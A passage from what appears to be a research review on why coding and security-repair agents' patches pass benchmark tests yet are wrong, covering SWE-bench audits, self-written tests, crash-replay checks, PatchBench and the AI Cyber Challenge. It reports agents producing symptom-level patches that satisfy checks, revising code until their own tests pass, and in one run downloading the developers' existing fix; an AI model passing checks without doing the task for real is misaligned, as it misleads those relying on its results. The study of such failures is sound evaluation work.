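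But a difference isn't always a mistake. Wang and colleagues read 77 of the 260 patches closely and judged 22 wrong and four correct. They could not decide on the other 51 because neither the issue nor the project's code made clear what the right behaviour was. The researchers made these judgements, not the projects' maintainers, who might have known the right behaviour.

Of the 22 wrong patches, 11 fixed the reported problem but broke something else, three made unrelated changes, six fixed the problem only in part, and two contained coding errors. Most of the errors were therefore side effects. The wider sample of 77 shows a similar pattern. In that sample, 21 patches differed from the developers' fixes because the agent changed behaviour that the developers had left alone, and only four because it omitted a change that they had made.

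From the sample, Wang and colleagues estimate that 11% of all passing patches were wrong, which would lower the three agents' scores by a little over six percentage points. This estimate counts the 51 undecided patches as correct. If all of them were wrong, the same calculation would give 31%. The true figure for these agents probably lies between the two. The range is wide because some requirements were unclear, which more testing would not resolve.

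### Errors in reading the results

Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, found that SWE-bench sometimes misread the test log. In some Django tasks, a test's log entry runs over two lines, with the test's name on the first and a description on the second. The benchmark's parser recorded the description as the name, so one test was listed as "Regression for #9362". The benchmark matches results to tests by name, so a wrong name can hide a failure.

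More than half the tasks in each of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of 300 tasks, had errors of this kind in their lists of tests. Most of the errors did no harm. But when Yu and colleagues corrected the parser, 79 patches on Verified and 64 on Lite that the benchmark had recorded as passing turned out to be wrong, even without any new tests. GenProg's harness had misread results a decade earlier, so faults in the software that runs tests and reads their results are evidently not limited to one old project.

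Yu and colleagues also had a language model write extra tests, and they reviewed by hand each case in which an agent's patch and the developers' fix behaved differently. One task was to make the plotting library seaborn handle missing data when fitting a curve. An agent's patch passed the original test, which left out values in both columns at once, but stopped with an error on the new test, which left out values in only one. Using the extra tests, they found that the original ones were too weak for 26 tasks in Verified and 23 in Lite.

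Together, the two corrections removed 169 passes from Verified and 176 from Lite. Studies often cite the total of 345, but the two sets share tasks, so it may count some patches twice. The effect on any one agent was modest. The leader on Verified fell from 55.0% to 53.6%, which put it level with the agent in second place.

### Why the rates can't be pooled

These figures count different things, so their average would have no clear meaning. Two more audits also differ in what they count. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a manual analysis of 251 patches from an agent running on GPT-4, in which 12.75% were wrong but had passed. *RoboBugBench* cites a study that found at least one wrong patch can pass for 77% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

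| Reported in | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | GenProg patches that pass the tests but are wrong | 105 of 110 |
| *What's in a Benchmark?* | Patches from one agent that pass but are wrong, by manual analysis | 12.75% of 251 |
| Wang and colleagues | Passing patches that fail the project's full test suite | 68 of 877 |
| Wang and colleagues | Passing patches that behave differently from the developers' fix | 260 of 877 |
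| Yu and colleagues | Passing patches that fail added tests, on the 26 Verified tasks with weak tests | 92 of 584 |
| *RoboBugBench* | Tasks for which at least one wrong patch can pass | 77% of tasks |

The 77% is a share of tasks. A task counts even if only one wrong patch passes among a hundred good ones, so the error rate among patches could still be low. The 92 of 584 covers only tasks that Yu and colleagues had already found to have weak tests, so the rate for all tasks must be lower. Wang and colleagues' 260 includes patches that are different but correct. Several of the audits use the same public submissions to the same benchmark, so they don't confirm each other as independent studies would.

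How researchers collect patches also affects the measured rate of wrong patches. *Unveiling Practical Shortcomings of Patch Overfitting Detection Techniques* (Williams, Avraam and colleagues, 2026) describes data sets that merge patches from tools run with different time limits. Some of these tools stop at the first passing patch, while others keep searching. Some researchers also add patches written by human developers to balance the numbers. When one team ran ten repair tools under equal conditions, the median number of different patches per tool and bug was two, but the mean was 6.7. A few bugs with many patches would therefore dominate any pooled rate.

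Finally, people disagree about what counts as wrong. Wu and colleagues chose not to pool the rates in their review, and they cite a study in which five professional developers judged each of 189 patches. All five agreed on 118 of them. In another data set of older patches, extra tests raised doubts about 16 patches that researchers had labelled correct. A second check found that ten of these were wrong and the other six were correct.

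### Whether newer models have narrowed the gap

Passing patches are wrong much less often than they used to be. About 95% of GenProg's passing patches were wrong, compared with between 11% and 31% for the agents that Wang and colleagues studied. The bugs and programming languages differ, but hardly enough to explain so large a change.

There is little evidence of further progress since then. *SWE-Proof* (2026) describes a September 2026 audit in which an automatic auditor wrote new tests for each patch that had passed SWE-bench Verified. A test counted if the agent's patch failed it and the developers' fix passed. The auditor overturned 26.8% of the patches. The closest earlier figure is Wang and colleagues' 29.6%. Both figures count differences from the developers' fix, so some of the overturned patches may be acceptable alternatives. Although the two figures are close, agents may still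 have improved, because a stronger auditor finds more differences in patches of the same quality.

*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* offers a better comparison because it tests three successive Claude models, from Sonnet 4.0 to Opus 4.7, on the same security patching tasks with the same checks. The share of patches that stopped the crash rose from 77.7% to 84.8% and then 90.2%. The share that passed the developers' tests also rose, but roughly one in three patches that stopped the crash still failed those tests. The models got better at repair, but stopping the crash remained poor evidence that a patch was correct. Opus 4.7 is no longer a leading model, and the newest ones may do better.

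*BenchChecker* (2026) examines contamination, where a task or its solution may have been in a model's training data. It compares the share of tasks resolved before and after contaminated ones are removed. The difference fell from 42.5% for models released in 2023 to 5.2% for those released in 2025. A small difference is a good sign for how well the models generalize, but it doesn't show whether the patches that pass are correct.

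Tests can also reject correct patches, and this error has become more important. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommends that developers stop using the benchmark, which OpenAI had helped to create. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know if the remaining failures were the models' fault. It reviewed the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of these, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, had tests that reject correct solutions. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) supports this by regrading failed patches from public submissions. When the researchers loosened only a requirement that seemed too specific, most of the patches they regraded passed.

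A benchmark score can therefore be too high or too low. Suppose an agent scores 80.9% and 11% of its passing patches are wrong. Its correct passing patches then solve only 72% of the tasks, but correct patches that the tests rejected could add as much as 16 points. Early agents failed most tasks because their patches were wrong, so false rejections hardly affected their scores. For an agent that fails only a fifth of the tasks, false rejections may account for many of the failures.

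Moving to a new benchmark doesn't remove false acceptances either. *RoboBugBench* tests repairs to robot software by checking what the robot does in a physics simulator instead of comparing printed results. When its developers applied the probe for wrong but passing patches, the benchmark did worse than SWE-bench Verified.

Held-out tests can also mislabel patches. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) started with 90 Django patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified. It took its labels from *SWE-ABS* (2026), one of several audits that strengthen a benchmark's tests. The 60 patches that failed the stronger tests were labeled wrong, and the 30 that passed were labeled correct. Closer inspection reversed 11 of these labels. Eight patches labeled wrong were correct. Seven of them had failed because a test required a detail that the issue never mentioned, such as the name of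 a helper function, and the other because the test itself was broken. Three patches labeled correct were wrong because they mishandled an input that the developers' fix handled but neither set of tests included.

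## Experiments on the tests that agents write for themselves

When a bug report doesn't include a test, an agent has to write one to check its fix, and it has to work out the correct result itself.

Before it has a patch, an agent can check that its test fails on the faulty code. Agentless, a widely used repair pipeline, keeps a new test only if it does. Jiang and colleagues point out that the test may fail for a reason other than the one in the bug report. A test with the wrong expected result will often fail on the faulty code too, and so be kept.

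### Why a test can repeat the patch's mistake

Suppose a shop offers free delivery on orders over €50, but a bug charges every customer for delivery. An agent misreads the rule as €50 or more, and uses that rule in both its patch and a test that expects free delivery on an order of exactly €50. The test fails on the faulty code and passes on the patched code, as a good reproduction test should, even though the patch applies the wrong rule.

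In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured how a model's faulty code affects the tests it writes next. They collected faulty solutions to short Python tasks from five language models and, for each task, kept the solution that failed the fewest reference tests. The model that wrote the solution then wrote tests. A test caught the fault if it failed on the faulty solution and passed on a correct one.

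The models caught about 25% of the faults when they wrote tests from the task description alone, but only about 14% when they wrote the tests after the faulty code. Once a model had the code, adding the task description raised the rate by only 1.9 percentage points. Prompting the model to reason step by step or to review its own tests did not close the gap.

Both sets of tests ran almost the same share of the code's lines, over 95%. The tests based only on the description caught the wrong behaviour more often than the other set, even though in many cases they triggered it less. The other set's weakness is therefore probably in its expected results.

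An agent can avoid part of this problem by writing the test first, in a fresh session that contains only the bug report. But the same model still has to interpret the report, and in this experiment such tests missed three quarters of the faults. Konstantinou and colleagues chose hard-to-find faults and used mostly small models, so a leading agent would probably do better.

### Whether a passing check has anything to do with the bug

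A test can also be correct but irrelevant to the bug. *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) gives the example of a date-formatting routine that mishandles locales, the conventions of a particular language or country. An agent edits the routine and writes a test that checks whether the output is a string. The test passes, but it would also have passed before the edit, because the routine always returned a string.

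To find out how common this is, Xu and Wu recorded every check that an agent ran after its first edit to the program. They separated the agent's test files from its changes to the program, then reran each check on the original faulty code, the candidate patch as it was at that point, and the developers' fix.

The experiment used OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol on 110 tasks. Half came from SWE-bench Verified and half from a newer collection of issues that users filed after the model's training data ended. The 643 completed runs contained 3,730 checks, of which 2,548 had passed when the agent ran them and gave comparable results when replayed.

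| On the faulty code | On the developers' fix | What the agent's pass shows | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | The patch changes the faulty behaviour, as the developers' fix does | 1,007 |
| Fails | Fails | The patch changes something, but the check would reject the developers' fix | 370 |
| Passes | Passes | The patch has not broken what the check covers | 1,141 |
| Passes | Fails | The patch keeps behaviour that the developers' fix removes | 30 |

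Of these checks, 46.0% fall in the last two rows. They also pass on the faulty code, so they can't show whether the bug is present. Of the checks outside the table, 797 had not passed for the agent, 370 did not allow a comparison (for example, because the test needed a function that existed only in the patch), and 15 gave inconsistent results.

A check that passes on both versions can still be a useful regression test, and many runs combined such checks with more informative ones. The problem arises when an agent has only checks that pass on both versions. In 23.8% of the runs in which Xu and Wu did not intervene, the agent submitted a patch with only these uninformative passes.

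Such a patch may still be correct, but the kind of evidence helped predict success on the benchmark's own tests. A statistical model that used this information ranked a successful run above an unsuccessful one about 69% of the time. Without the information, the figure was 52%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

Xu and Wu then tested whether telling the agent about the limits of its passing checks would help. They ran each task twice under each of three conditions. In the first, the agent received no messages. In the second, each new passing check triggered a reminder that a pass may cover only part of the issue. In the third, the system immediately reran each new passing check on the faulty code and reported the result, for example, "This check also passes on the original buggy version."

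| Share of runs | No message | Reminder | Replay result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ended with only uninformative passes | 23.8% | 21.4% | 13.6% |
| Had at least one check that fails on the faulty code | 72.9% | 75.8% | 83.2% |
| Resolved the task | 65.9% | 66.0% | 66.8% |

Compared with the reminder, the replay result cut uninformative endings by 7.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 12.9). Xu and Wu had decided in advance that the smallest effect of practical interest was 10 points. The feedback therefore very probably changes what agents check, but the effect may be smaller than the researchers considered important.

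Repair success did not detectably change, but the experiment could have missed a benefit. The feedback changed how the run ended in fewer than one run in ten. Even a 30-point increase in success in those runs would have raised the overall rate by little more than two points, too little for this experiment to detect.

A repair loop could give the same feedback on a new bug, since the replay needs only the original code. The replay took a median of 11 seconds per run. Two smaller experiments, on 20 of the tasks, gave mixed results. With a second OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-terra, 40.5% of runs without messages ended with only uninformative passes. The plain reminder cut this by 7.5 percentage points, and adding the replay result had no detectable further effect. When the software around GPT-5.6-sol required a separate verification phase before submission, 8.3% of runs ended this way, compared with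 18.9% on the same tasks without that phase. Requiring verification may reduce such runs more than either message does.

Asking agents to write more tests doesn't seem to help. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) compared prompts that encouraged or discouraged test-writing, using four models and 2,000 pairs of runs. Changing the prompt made no statistically significant difference to any model's success, although it substantially changed the resources three of them used. Xu and Wu report that the same study found most of the agents' checks only printed values for the model to read and contained no assertions.

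### Revising a patch until it passes the agent's own test

*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) measured how often patches that pass a generated test are wrong. For each of 449 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, one system wrote a patch and another wrote a reproduction test, both using the same language model. If the patch failed, the model had up to 15 rounds to read the errors and revise the patch, the test or both.

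| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| First patches that passed the generated test | 229 | 176 |
| Of these, failed the held-out tests | 50 (21.8%) | 58 (33.0%) |
| Additional patches that passed after revision | 22 | 22 |
| Of these, failed the held-out tests | 14 (63.6%) | 13 (59.1%) |
| All passing patches that failed the held-out tests | 64 of 251 (25.5%) | 71 of 198 (35.9%) |

Most of the patches that passed only after revision were wrong. One likely reason is that these were the harder tasks, on which a pass is weaker evidence. Another is that the model could read the test and write code to satisfy it. Ahmed and colleagues tried to prevent this by hiding the test from the model, but 13 of Claude's 18 new passes and 12 of GPT-4o's 17 were still wrong. This suggests that task difficulty mattered more, although the numbers are small.

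When the patch and the test disagreed, the models usually changed the patch. In 18 of Claude's 22 successful revisions, it changed only the patch, and in three it changed only the test. Changing the patch is a mistake when the test is at fault, because it can break a correct patch. Two tasks that Claude had solved became unsolved, and the net gain from the procedure was five tasks out of 449.

When the researchers also gave the models the developers' own tests for each bug, far fewer of the passing patches were wrong, but 13 of Claude's 223 and 22 of GPT-4o's 194 broke behaviour that the project's older tests check. So even a very good reproduction test doesn't replace regression tests. Both models are several generations old, and current ones may overfit less.

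### Rejecting wrong patches without losing correct ones

A loop can also use generated tests as a filter, discarding any fix that fails them. In *SWT-Bench*, Mündler, Müller and colleagues (2024) had an agent called SWE-agent write both fixes and tests, and kept only the fixes that passed all the agent's tests. Of the fixes they kept, 47.8% were correct, more than double the share without the filter. But the filter kept only 20% of the correct fixes, which is a heavy loss for a loop that makes only one attempt.

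The agent also seldom succeeded at both fixing and testing the same bug. Of 276 issues, it fixed 50 and wrote a valid reproduction test for 44, but it did both for seven, close to the eight or so expected by chance. If misreading the issue had been the main cause of failure, the agent should have tended to get both right or both wrong. Mündler and colleagues found simpler problems in many of the tests, such as syntax errors or tests that passed on the faulty code.

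Newer agents reproduce far more bugs, but their tests still reject many correct patches. In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 82,579 patches, about a third of them correct, for 619 tasks in ten programming languages. They ran each agent's tests on the faulty code, the developers' fix and every patch for the task. The table gives the results for three of the models.

| Model | Tasks where the tests fail on the faulty code and pass on the developers' fix | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Tasks that also have every patch sorted correctly |
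|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.29% | 88.57% | 50.20% | 9.21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.11% | 83.74% | 62.19% | 7.92% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.17% | 85.91% | 66.76% | 7.11% |

The last column is a very strict measure because misjudging a single patch fails the whole task, and an average task has about 45 correct patches and 89 wrong ones. The rates for individual patches matter more to a repair loop. GPT-5.6-sol's tests accepted half the correct patches and at most 11% of the wrong ones, so a pass multiplies the odds that a patch is correct by roughly 4.4 or more. The imaginary check in the earlier calculation had a similar multiplier, 4.75, but accepted 95% of the correct patches. An agent that relied on GPT-5.6-sol's tests would reject half its correct patches and start editing them.

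These rates come from difficult tasks, because Lu and colleagues removed issues that models could easily reproduce. They also labelled patches using the benchmarks' official tests, which can be wrong or check for more than the bug report describes.

In one example, the web server Caddy failed to start when its default_bind setting listed several addresses. GPT-5.6-sol's test did not check the order of the addresses, so it accepted a patch that counts as wrong under the official tests, which do check the order. It also required an error when the setting was empty, so it rejected a patch that counts as correct. The bug report specifies neither behaviour, and a careful human could have written the same test.

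Training a model to write better tests may also improve its repairs. Lu and colleagues took a small open model already trained on repair examples and trained it further on test-writing examples. Its average success on SWE-bench Verified rose from 67.5% to 71.8%. However, they did not compare this with an equal amount of extra training on repair, so the gain may partly come from more training of any kind.

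### Choosing which old tests to run

An established project already has regression tests, so an agent has to choose which ones to run rather than write its own. *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (Chen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) found that a full test suite took almost 24 minutes on average for SWE-bench tasks, which is too slow to repeat after every edit.

SWE-agent lets the language model decide which tests to run and when. Agentless runs the full suite once on the original code and gives the model a list of the tests that pass. The model removes tests that a correct fix might fail because it changes the behaviour they expect. Agentless then runs the remaining tests on every candidate patch and keeps those that fail the fewest.

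The model makes this choice without tracing which code each test runs. If a patch changes a shared function, it may break a distant feature whose tests mention neither the function nor the bug. Jiang and colleagues write that an irrelevant test can reject a correct patch, and that leaving out a relevant one can let a regression through. Some tools trace these dependencies, but the survey found that current repair systems don't use them and that the available tools for Python can also miss affected tests.

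Chen and colleagues found that only 28% of the tests Agentless selected actually run the faulty functions. On average, the selected tests covered 66% of the lines that the full suite covers in those functions, so a patch could break the other lines without failing a selected test. In one Django task, Agentless chose a wrong patch after leaving out five tests that the patch would have failed, including some for integer fields.

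The tool TestPrune has a model guess which functions are suspicious and pick ten test files. It then measures which lines each test runs and selects a small set that covers as much of those functions as possible. The set contained nine tests on average, took 52 seconds and covered 71% of the relevant lines. With these tests, Trae Agent solved 351 of 500 tasks instead of 325, and SWE-agent solved 186 of 300 instead of 170.

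Those totals do not show that Trae Agent failed 17 tasks with TestPrune that it had solved without it, and that SWE-agent failed eight. This happened mainly because the selected tests covered general behaviour but not the bug. When they all passed, the agent stopped, although further work might have led it to the right fix. As in Xu and Wu's experiment, an uninformative pass can make an agent stop too early.

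In *TDAD*, Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026) gave an agent a map from code to tests, based on function calls, imports and file names. On 100 tasks, a small open model broke 562 previously passing tests without the map and 155 with it. The model broke 799 when it was instructed to write tests first but didn't have the map.

The improvement is narrower than these totals suggest. Without the map, two patches for the astronomy library Astropy accounted for 402 of the 562 broken tests. With it, the agent broke 12 tests on one of those tasks and produced no patch for the other. The share of patches that broke at least one test rose slightly, from 30% (26 of 86) without the map to 34% (25 of 74) with it.

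An agent can run a small selection of tests while it revises a patch and still run the full suite once before release. For the SWE-bench projects, the full run would add about 24 minutes per fix.

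## Experiments on security patches: stopping the crash or fixing the fault

An agent that repairs a security vulnerability often doesn't have to write a reproduction test. Fuzzing tools find many memory faults by feeding a program huge numbers of semi-random inputs until one makes it crash. That input becomes the proof-of-concept input, and the check is to run it again. Nobody has to work out the correct result, because a program shouldn't crash on any input.

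The check takes few resources and is fully automatic, but it is also easy to pass. Meta released a benchmark of such repairs, AutoPatchBench, in April 2025, and illustrates the task with a C function that copies text into a space for eight characters. Longer text overruns the space and crashes the program. The example fix copies only the first seven characters and uses the eighth position to mark the end. Refusing longer text or making room for it would also stop the crash. If the text is a customer's name, only making room for it is likely to be right, but all three fixes pass the check.

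*ExploreRepair* (Tran, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 75,807 publicly listed vulnerabilities, only 4.1% of which had a public triggering input within a year of disclosure. Repair loops that depend on replaying a crash can't test patches for the rest unless someone supplies an input privately or the agent constructs one.

### What a crash report leaves out

The crash report usually comes from a sanitizer, a set of extra checks that the compiler builds into the program. The most common one, AddressSanitizer, looks for illegal memory accesses. Other faults, such as some integer overflows, need a different sanitizer, so a clean run with AddressSanitizer shows only that the input causes no fault of the kind it detects.

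The report includes a crash stack, which lists the functions that were active when the program stopped, starting with the innermost. In Meta's example, the stack lists the standard copying function, the function that called it, and the main program. The mistake is in the second of these, so it's easy to find from the stack. In many other cases, as with mruby's method cache, the faulty function has finished before the crash and isn't on the stack.

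Meta built a simple repair loop that had the model assume the cause was somewhere on the stack. With the models of early 2025, it stopped the crash in about 60% of 113 tasks, but only 5% to 11% of the tasks produced a patch that also passed further fuzzing and a comparison with the developers' fix. Security experts read 44 patches by one model, all of which had passed ten minutes of fuzzing, and accepted five. The model produced superficial fixes more often when it retried within the same conversation. These models are long out of date, but the gap between stopping a crash and repairing the fault remains.

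### An error in mruby's compiler

*PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a vulnerability whose cause does not appear in the crash stack. The vulnerability, CVE-2022-1276, is another fault in mruby, the Ruby interpreter from the earlier example. mruby compiles a program into simple instructions, which a virtual machine then executes. The compiler and the virtual machine must use the same convention for passing arguments to a method. The compiler gives each argument its own slot if there are 14 or fewer, and passes them all in an array if there are 15 or more.

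The error affects assignments to part of a string, which mruby treats as method calls. Besides the ordinary arguments, such a call uses one slot for the new value and can use another for a keyword argument. The compiler therefore has to start packing at 13 ordinary arguments (13 + 1 + 1 = 15). One line of the compiler sets this limit correctly, but a later line compares the number of arguments with 14.

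A call with exactly 13 ordinary arguments and a keyword argument then goes wrong in three steps:

1. The compiler finds that 13 is below 14 and leaves all 15 arguments in separate slots.
2. The virtual machine counts 15 arguments and expects an array.
3. It treats an ordinary argument as the address of that array and reads memory that it shouldn't, and the sanitizer stops the program.

By then the compiler has finished, so the crash stack lists only functions in the virtual machine. The developers corrected the comparison in the compiler. An agent instead made the virtual machine check that the value is an array just before the point of the crash. Like the defensive patch for PHP's range(), this stops the reported crash but leaves the faulty comparison in place.

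The consequences are worse than in the PHP case. The virtual machine reads arguments in several places, and the agent guarded only one, so a similar assignment to part of an array still causes a crash. If the first argument is an array, the new check accepts it, and the virtual machine unpacks it as if it were the whole argument list. The program then keeps running with the wrong values. A second crashing input would expose the unguarded places, but only someone who examined the program's output would notice the wrong values.

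### Edits at the crash site and copies of old fixes

The mruby case comes from SEC-bench, a set of 300 repair tasks that tests each patch only on the original input. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running on the model GPT-5.6 Sol, passes 97.3% of the tasks. Shen and colleagues found that 81% of the patches edited a function on the crash stack. In 92 tasks, the developers had fixed the fault outside the crash stack, but Codex still edited a function on the stack in 64% of them. This suggests that the agent often works from the symptom, although 64% is not an error rate, because a guard near the crash can be a legitimate repair.

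These are old, public vulnerabilities, so a model may also have seen the developers' fix during training. To look for signs of this, Shen and colleagues scored each patch's similarity to the developers' fix from 0 to 1 and counted a patch as memorized if it scored above 0.75. The changed lines account for 60% of the score, and the structure of the surrounding code for the rest. The score ignores comments and the wording of messages.

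When three models received only the vulnerable piece of code, an average of 11% of their patches passed this threshold. When the same models worked as agents with the whole project in front of them, the average was 25%:

| Model and agent | Model alone | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex | 8.3% | 22.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude Code | 10.7% | 27.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash with OpenHands | 13.0% | 24.3% |

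Shen and colleagues suggest that the fuller context helps a model recall the old fix. The context could equally help it work out the fix, since many memory faults have an obvious repair, such as adding a missing size check. To set the threshold, three researchers judged whether pairs of patches were similar, which can't distinguish a remembered fix from a derived one. The 25% is therefore the share of near-copies, and it isn't known how many of those the model recalled.

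Agents can also look up an existing fix. Le and colleagues ran Claude Code with its default web access on a fault in xz, a compression package for the Go language. The agent searched for the faulty function, downloaded the developers' fix and followed it. In another run, it searched the project's version history and found an earlier commit with the same change. Both patches passed the developers' tests, but when an agent has found the fix this way, passing is not evidence that it can repair a new fault.

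### PatchBench

Shen and colleagues built PatchBench to make both shortcuts harder. It has 213 tasks from 32 C and C++ projects, and in every task the developers' fix lies outside the crash stack. The researchers moved each old vulnerability into the newest compatible version of its project. They then rewrote the surrounding code, for example by renaming variables and reordering blocks, so that the historical patch no longer applied, and prepared a reference patch for each task by hand. In tests of three agents, at most 1.4% of the patches now counted as near-copies.

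The agents receive the code, the crash report, the original input, and commands for compiling the program and running that input. Their instructions tell them to fix the root cause, but the one ready-made check is the crash. The benchmark then examines the patch much more thoroughly:

1. The patched program must run the original input without a sanitizer error.
2. It must also survive related inputs. The researchers fuzz the vulnerable program for 20 minutes and keep the inputs that crash it but don't crash the reference version. Half the time goes to a fuzzer that follows the path of the original input and then branches off. This found a median of 33 new crashing inputs per vulnerability, compared with four from ordinary fuzzing.
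3. On benign inputs, which crash neither version, the patched program must cause no new sanitizer error, and its output must match that of the reference version. Depending on the program, the output might be a decoded value or a file.
4. It must pass every one of the project's unit tests, which each examine a small part of the program, that the reference version passes.

The table gives results for six of the 11 agents. Atlantis is a specialized system from a competition described below, and it had up to four times the budget of the others.

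| Agent | Original input | Related crashing inputs too | All checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| Atlantis, both models | 92.0% | 70.9% | 48.4% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 44.1% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |
| Average of all 11 | 83.1% | 65.9% | 45.3% |

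Testing only the original input inflates the solve rate by a factor of 1.83 on average. It also ranks the agents incorrectly. GPT-5 stops far more crashes than Gemini 3.5 Flash but solves slightly fewer tasks.

Codex's patches stopped the original crash in 207 tasks, but 81 of them failed a later check. With 33 of these, the program still crashed on a related input. The other 48 prevented a crash on every input tested but changed what the program does. Testing with more attack inputs alone would therefore have missed more than half of the wrong patches. Ordinary unit tests caught some of the changed behaviour, but without the comparison of outputs, the average solve rate would have been 8.1 points higher.

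In about half of the 81 failures, Codex placed a narrow guard near the crash. Other agents made different mistakes. In assimp, a library for 3D models, a loop skipped a face of the model without advancing its counter. Claude Code rewrote the loop with a new counter, which stopped the overflow but changed the number of faces in the result. In nDPI, which analyses network traffic, the agent Buttercup deleted the whole block that extracts information about encrypted connections. GenProg, which edited code without analysing what it did, had removed features in the same way.

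When Shen and colleagues raised the budget from $5 to $25 per task, Codex's solve rate rose only from 59.2% to 61.5%. Even at $5, it had used up its budget on only 6.6% of the tasks. In most of its failures, Codex had stopped on its own with the crash gone, and more time would have been of little use because it had no sign of a remaining problem.

PatchBench deliberately contains hard cases, so its rates don't apply to vulnerabilities in general. In SEC-bench, the developers' fix lay outside the crash stack in only 92 of 300 tasks. The repair system in *Prism* (2026) did worse when the repair site was missing from the crash stack, fixing 13 of 21 such vulnerabilities compared with 64 of the other 71. Incomplete fixes are still common in other collections. In *P2Patch* (2026), an agent attacked patches that a repair loop had accepted and found a way around them in 41% of runs, across 101 vulnerabilities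 in C, C++ and Java.

Even PatchBench accepts some wrong patches. When the researchers read the Codex patches it had accepted, they found that 7.1% left part of the root cause unfixed.

### Four stages of checking, three generations of models

The earlier comparison of three Claude models comes from Le and colleagues. They used a more varied set of 112 past bugs from 84 projects, with 25 bugs in C or C++, 62 in Go and 25 in Rust. Their four checks are the build, the proof-of-concept input, the project's old regression tests and the developers' tests.

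| Model | Stopped the crash | Passed the old tests | Passed the developers' tests | Crash-stopping patches that failed the developers' tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% | 43.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% | 43.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% | 32.7% |

The old regression tests barely help to tell good patches from bad ones, since about 95% of patches pass them whichever model wrote the patch. The developers' tests are far more selective and also cover the crash. Across 734 results from all the experiments, only one patch passed them without stopping the crash.

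From the oldest model to the newest, the pass rate on the developers' tests rose by 17 percentage points and the share of stopped crashes by 12.5, although the second figure had less room to rise. These figures don't support Le and colleagues' conclusion that newer models have become better at suppressing symptoms and have improved much more slowly on the developers' tests. The results do show that a benchmark based only on crashes would look almost finished, with 90% of crashes stopped, when nearly 40% of the bugs still lacked a patch that passed the developers' tests.

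The score also depends on what the agent is told about the checks. In one experiment, Le and colleagues added each project's build and test commands to the instructions. Among the C and C++ bugs, the share of stopped crashes rose from 72% to 92%, though with only 25 bugs, that is five more crashes. Two more patches also passed the developers' tests. C and C++ projects build in many different ways, and an agent has to build the program to try out its patch. Results barely changed for Go and Rust projects, which mostly use standard commands.

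For the Go bugs, showing the agent the proof-of-concept input used to test its patches mostly helped it pass that test. The input is a short, readable program. With access to it, the number of stopped crashes rose from 43 to 59 out of 62, but the number of patches that passed the developers' tests rose only from 26 to 30. For the C and C++ bugs, where the input is usually an unreadable file and the agent already had the crash stack, access to the input changed neither number.

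### Correct fixes that the harness failed

Some failures were unrelated to the patch. In Fiber, a web framework for Go, an agent fixed the root cause and extended an existing test to cover it, which is good practice. The developers had changed the same test file in their own fix, so the harness could not insert their version because the changes conflicted. It recorded a failed patch without running the developers' test.

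Le and colleagues found such collisions, which penalize agents that write tests, in about 32% of the cases in one full run. Their remedy is to restore the original test files before adding the developers' tests. They also advise benchmark designers to distinguish tests that couldn't be added from tests that failed when reporting results.

Claude Code also lost time waiting for safety checks. It sends each shell command to a smaller model for a check before running it, but the researchers' setup had no connection to that model, so every command waited about two minutes for a reply that never came. On a large project, which needs many commands, an agent could run out of time while making good progress. The agent's log showed nothing unusual, and the researchers found the cause only in the records of requests to the models.

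### Patches from the AI Cyber Challenge

Some of the best evidence from human reviewers comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In the August 2025 final, systems from seven teams worked unattended for about 143 hours to find and repair vulnerabilities in open-source software. The organizers had planted most of the 63 vulnerabilities, so the models couldn't have memorized those fixes.

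Shen and colleagues cite the competition for the finding that 16% to 38% of patches that passed all automatic checks were wrong. This range combines two separate measurements reported in the primary study, *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026).

The lower figures come from the competition itself, where the organizers tested each patch against crashing inputs from all the teams. Atlantis, the winning system, submitted 37 patches, and six (16%) were wrong. Buttercup, the runner-up, had five wrong patches out of 24 (21%). Both systems had checked their patches before submitting them. Among the other finalists, one submitted only 11 patches, all correct, while two others got 68% and 77% of theirs wrong, mostly because of bursts of bad submissions on one or two challenges.

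The 38% comes from a later laboratory experiment on the same vulnerabilities, using Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Of 53 patches that passed the build, the crash replay and the functional tests, reviewers judged 20 wrong. A simpler agent taken from Atlantis had 26 wrong patches out of 57, or 46%, which the quoted range omits.

The wrong patches include faults that a crash check could hardly catch:

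- In the image library libavif, a patch stopped the crash but produced the wrong colours along the edges of pictures.
- In a Java library for compressed archives, a patch turned relative links into absolute ones when it should only have checked that they were safe.
- In programs that got stuck in an endless loop, agents often set a fixed limit on the number of rounds and left the cause of the loop alone.
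- In mongoose, a networking library, the crash report named source files that the build didn't use directly. Agents repaired those files and missed the combined file that the compiler actually read.

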